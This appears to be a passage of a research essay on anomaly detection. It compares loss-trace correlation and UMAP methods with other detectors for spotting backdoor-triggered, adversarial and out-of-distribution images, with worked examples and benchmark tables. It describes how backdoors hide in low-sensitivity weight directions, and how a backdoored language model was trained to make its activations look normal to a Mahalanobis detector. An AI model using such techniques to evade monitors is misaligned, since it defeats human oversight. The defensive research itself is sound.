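The average losses are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. Subtracting them leaves (−0.15, 0.05, −0.05, 0.15) for the trusted airplane, (−0.3, 0, 0, 0.3) for the new airplane and (−0.5, 0.1, 0.7, −0.3) for the triggered cat. If a and b are two of these lists, the correlation is

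Σₜ aₜbₜ / √(Σₜ aₜ² · Σₜ bₜ²)

For the two real airplanes this is 0.09 / √(0.05 × 0.18) ≈ 0.95. For the trusted airplane and the triggered cat, the four products are 0.075, 0.005, −0.035 and −0.045, which add up to zero.

| Pair | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane and new airplane | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Trusted airplane and triggered cat | 0 | 1 |
| New airplane and triggered cat | 0.15 | 0.85 |

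A detector can use these correlations without drawing a map. It averages a new image's correlation with every image in a trusted set and flags the image if the average is low. A variant averages within each class and uses the highest class average, because a real airplane image only needs to correlate with other airplane images.

Correlation does not depend on how large the losses are or how much they swing. The new airplane's losses are twice as high as the trusted one's, yet the two correlate almost perfectly. Triggered images tend to have especially large swings, which would dominate a measure that took size into account. But size is also useful information, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried a second measure, the concordance correlation coefficient, which is lower when the losses differ in average or spread. For the two real airplanes in the example, the coefficient would be only about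 0.4.

The combination of loss traces and UMAP comes from Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*. They trained a small transformer to add and divide with numbers that wrap round to zero after 96, like hours on a clock. On a map of 10,000 problems, addition and division formed two clusters, and divisions of zero, whose answer is always zero, formed a third, small one. This is good evidence that loss traces can reveal differences in what a network computes.

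The similarities were more mixed with ImageNet photographs. Some of the most strongly correlated images showed the same kind of thing, but others shared a texture, a colour, a round shape or a cluttered layout. Two images can therefore have similar traces because they look alike, which matters for house numbers. Adam and colleagues describe the method as a way to find hypotheses, because it measures correlation and not causation.

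### Why a hidden trigger should stand out

In a network with only two weights, the loss on ordinary photographs might depend on one weight and the loss on triggered images on the other. If the noise moves the two weights independently, the traces of ordinary and triggered images will be uncorrelated.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a real backdoor has to come close to this. An attacker wants the network to stay accurate on clean images, so the backdoor has to rely mostly on combinations of weights that matter little for ordinary photographs. They checked this on a network that classified shrunken images of handwritten digits. It had about 12,500 weights, few enough to calculate how sensitive the clean loss is to weight changes in every direction. The 208 most sensitive directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, while reaching 90% for triggered images took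 1,605.

The argument depends on somebody having hidden a mechanism in the network. Nobody does that for a house number or an ordinary adversarial example, so the theory gives much less reason to expect those inputs to stand out, and experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

On backdoors the method performs very well. The main test covers 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training images poisoned, and scores each defence by

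½ · (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1)

where a rise in either counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 98% to 3% and accuracy from 93% to 91% scores 0.965. For comparison, ANP removes suspicious neurons from the network, and STRIP checks how a prediction changes when the input does.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 (7 attacks) | All 25 tests |
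|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.931 | 0.800 |
| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.833 |
| Average correlation with trusted images | 0.930 | 0.890 |
| Highest class average | 0.963 | 0.910 |
| Highest class average, concordance | 0.938 | 0.928 |
| Distance to trusted images on the map | 0.975 | 0.972 |

The method in the last row needs all the test images at once, so a system that has to answer each input as it arrives could not use it in this form. The method scores each image by its average distance on the map to the ten nearest trusted images, and it probably benefits because triggered images resemble one another.

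These scores are somewhat optimistic because each detector that works on incoming images used the threshold that maximised its score, and a defender would not know that threshold. The method's lead shrinks when the attacker poisons only 0.1% of the training images, where it scores 0.63 and the best rival scores 0.59. The method takes about 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 steps, compared with 0.003 for STRIP.

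The trusted set can be small. With one CIFAR-10 backdoor, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 98.8%. But the trusted set needs to be clean. When 5% of its images carried the same trigger, the AUROC of the highest class average fell from 99.7% to 87.8%.

Loss traces may also be harder to evade than activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a language model with a backdoor and an extra penalty that made its activations on triggered inputs look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. That detector's AUROC was 66.0%, while loss traces separated triggered and untriggered inputs perfectly. But the penalty targeted only activations, so the experiment does not show whether loss traces would still work if an attacker trained against them too.

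### Four kinds of input in one network

For the four-way comparison, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network with a "blended" backdoor, in which the trigger is a second picture mixed into the whole image. The attacker had poisoned 1% of the training images, or 500 of the 50,000, and wanted every triggered image to get class 0, airplane. They collected traces over 2,000 steps for four kinds of input:

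- ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs
- photographs with the trigger
- adversarial examples made with 100 steps of PGD, which could change each pixel value by at most 8/255
- house numbers from the SVHN test set

The researchers designed each adversarial example to make the model mistake an image for the next class on the list, such as an airplane for an automobile or a cat for a deer. They left out trucks, the last class, because the next target would have been airplane, the backdoor's class, and an attack aimed at that class might have imitated the trigger.

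On the resulting map, images group mainly by class. Within each class, ordinary and adversarial images form separate subgroups. In the airplane class, real airplanes and triggered images are clearly separated. The house numbers form their own subgroups, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe as distant from all the other kinds.

The result is consistent with the differences between these inputs described in the previous section. It is preliminary evidence, as they say, because it comes from one network, one trigger, one attack and one far-OOD dataset. They judge the separation by looking at the figure and give no AUROC for any pair of groups in it.

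Tests of similar detectors suggest that another model could give a different result. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many detectors on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues perfectly separated two such behaviours in an arithmetic model of this type. This result is encouraging but covers only one task.

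### What the distances on the map mean

UMAP is designed to keep each image close to its nearest neighbours, and it preserves the distances between unrelated groups much less reliably. Suppose images within each of three groups are 0.1 apart, groups A and B are 0.8 apart, and groups A and C are 1.1 apart. If the groups are large, every image's nearest neighbours come from its own group. UMAP then has little information about whether B or C is closer to A, so it may place C closer to A than B is.

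The position of the house numbers therefore shows that few of them have close neighbours among the other inputs. We can't conclude from it that they differ more from ordinary photographs than triggered images do. Even the original distances would help little with that comparison, because an image whose trace is unrelated to all the others is at a distance of about 1 from each of them.

Another difficulty is that none of the adversarial examples targeted the airplane class, while the network classifies nearly every triggered image as an airplane. Since the map groups images mainly by class, it would put most adversarial and triggered images in different places even if the network processed them in similar ways. A direct comparison would need adversarial examples that the network also classifies as airplanes. Those are the most likely to overlap with the backdoor, as they did for two of the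 stealthy triggers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied.

It is also unclear how the images came to be grouped by class. According to the paper's appendix, the mapping procedure sets the distance between any two images with the same predicted class to infinity, so UMAP never treats them as neighbours. This rule is sensible because, if the noise happens to raise the airplane logit for every input, the loss falls for every image the network classifies as an airplane, whatever the image shows, and the traces correlate for an uninteresting reason.

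Adam and colleagues used a similar rule on ImageNet, where an image of a terrier can still have neighbours among images of other dog breeds. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and few of them are as similar to each other as dog breeds are. If the rule applied to the four-way map, no two images that the network classifies as airplanes could be neighbours, even though the images are supposed to group mainly by class.

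The appendix refers to this procedure when describing the four-way map, but the main text gives the distance simply as 1 minus the correlation. The map may have left out the rule, or images of one class may have come together indirectly because they had the same neighbours in other classes, but the paper doesn't explain which.

If the map did leave out the rule, some of the grouping by class may come from shared shifts in the logits. The separation within the airplane class would still be meaningful, because a shared shift brings real airplanes and triggered images closer together.

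The larger worry about the house numbers is that they are smooth, tightly cropped and similar to one another. Loss traces can correlate between images that share a texture or layout, and the map does not show how much of the grouping comes from this similarity and how much from unfamiliar content. Adding near-OOD images, such as CIFAR-100 photographs, would have made the test harder.

### How well the same method detects each kind

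Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested near-OOD images separately, using OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark. For this test, they replaced the loss on one predicted class in the trace with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far all ten probabilities have moved from their original values.

The change is useful for images to which the classifier assigns similar probabilities across several classes. Suppose a three-class network assigns an image of a house number probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and then 40%, 10% and 50% after its weights change. The loss on the original top class stays the same, but the divergence rises from 0 to 0.27.

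These are the AUROCs on the benchmark:

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Trace concordance, one image at a time | 86.5% | 90.4% |
| Trace map, all images at once | 85.2% | 93.9% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% |
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The trace map scores 0.9 points higher than the nearest-neighbour detector on the far-OOD group and 5.4 points lower on the near-OOD group. The version that scores one image at a time is slightly worse than MSP on both. So although house numbers occupy a clearly separate part of the four-way map, the method is little or no better than much simpler detectors at flagging far-OOD images, and it is worse at flagging near-OOD ones.

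The 93.9% may also flatter the trace map, which, like Xu and colleagues' detector, benefits from seeing many similar foreign images in one test.

On adversarial examples the method is much stronger. Using the map on a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor, Lyons Keenan and colleagues got these AUROCs:

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PGD | 98.2% |
| AutoAttack | 97.2% |
| Square (random changes, no gradients) | 88.8% |
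| FGSM | 88.0% |

MSP and Mahalanobis distance did far worse in Kozyra and Reinert's tests, but those tests used a different network and scored images individually, so the results are only roughly comparable. All of these attacks were also designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector.

EleutherAI, a research group, reports in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that off-the-shelf techniques detect adversarial images fairly easily, though it did not test attacks on the detectors themselves. It also found that methods meant to track a network's mechanisms did not consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations. Other researchers therefore need to replicate the large advantage that Lyons Keenan and colleagues report on backdoors.

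The loss-trace method performs unremarkably on unfamiliar images but well against attacks, so testing it only on unfamiliar images would miss its strength. However, no single version of the method produced all these results, which weakens the comparison. The OOD figures come from a different kind of trace and different settings, and the adversarial figures come from a different network than the four-way map.

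### One alarm for every kind of error

Gorbett and Blanchard seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*. They found that one simple classifier could recognise misclassified, corrupted, out-of-distribution and adversarial images together.

For each image, they recorded 2,048 activations from the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, along with the ten class probabilities sorted by size. They then trained a linear classifier on these 2,058 numbers to separate images the network labels correctly from images it gets wrong. Of the corrupted and adversarial images, they used only those that had fooled the network.

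With all the errors combined, the linear classifier had an AUROC of 96.9%, against 92.5% for MSP. The classifier reached 97.3% on a network trained with outlier exposure. The activations evidently contain information beyond the network's confidence. When Gorbett and Blanchard kept only images with a top probability above 99.999%, MSP fell to 51.3%, while the linear classifier scored 92.2%.

The joint classifier failed on PGD images, which were an exception because the network was more confident about them than about images it labelled correctly. It was less confident about the other errors. Gorbett and Blanchard concluded that PGD needs a separate classifier, which works almost perfectly.

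They also trained linear classifiers to tell the three kinds of error apart. The AUROC was 98.8% for FGSM against CIFAR-100 images, 98.1% for FGSM against corrupted images, and 93.5% for corrupted against CIFAR-100 images. With MSP, the AUROCs were between 54% and 68%. The three kinds of error therefore differ in their activations, as they do on the four-way map, even though a single boundary can separate most of the errors from correctly labelled images.

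The three kinds of abnormal input can form separate clusters even if a single straight line divides them all from ordinary images. For example, with two features, ordinary images might lie near (0, 0), house numbers near (4, 0), triggered images near (0, 4) and adversarial images near (3, 3). The line where the features add up to 2 has the ordinary images on one side and all three abnormal groups on the other. A detector that learned only from house numbers might use the first feature alone, which would not distinguish triggered images from ordinary ones.

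| Rule for flagging an image | House numbers | Triggered images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features add up to more than 2 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| The first feature is more than 2 | Flagged | Missed | Flagged |

Both rules score perfectly on house numbers, so the SVHN test does not distinguish between them. A detector that measured distance from the ordinary images in every direction would also catch all three groups without examples of any of them, but only if its features include the direction in which each group differs.

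Gorbett and Blanchard tested something close to this by leaving one kind of error out of training. The last column gives the AUROC on each kind when the linear classifier was trained only on the other three.

| Kind of error | MSP | Trained on this kind | Trained on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.4% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Corrupted images | 94.5% | 98.2% | 95.2% |
| Misclassified photographs | 93.0% | 93.9% | 86.3% |
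| Adversarial (FGSM) | 83.0% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

A classifier detected nearly all the house numbers without having trained on any. It did no better than MSP on adversarial examples it had not seen, and worse than MSP on ordinary photographs that the network had misclassified. Of the four kinds of image, house numbers were the easiest to detect without training on them, so a detector can do very well on them and still miss many of the others. Using SVHN as a stand-in for attacks would require training a detector on house numbers alone and testing it on adversarial and triggered images.
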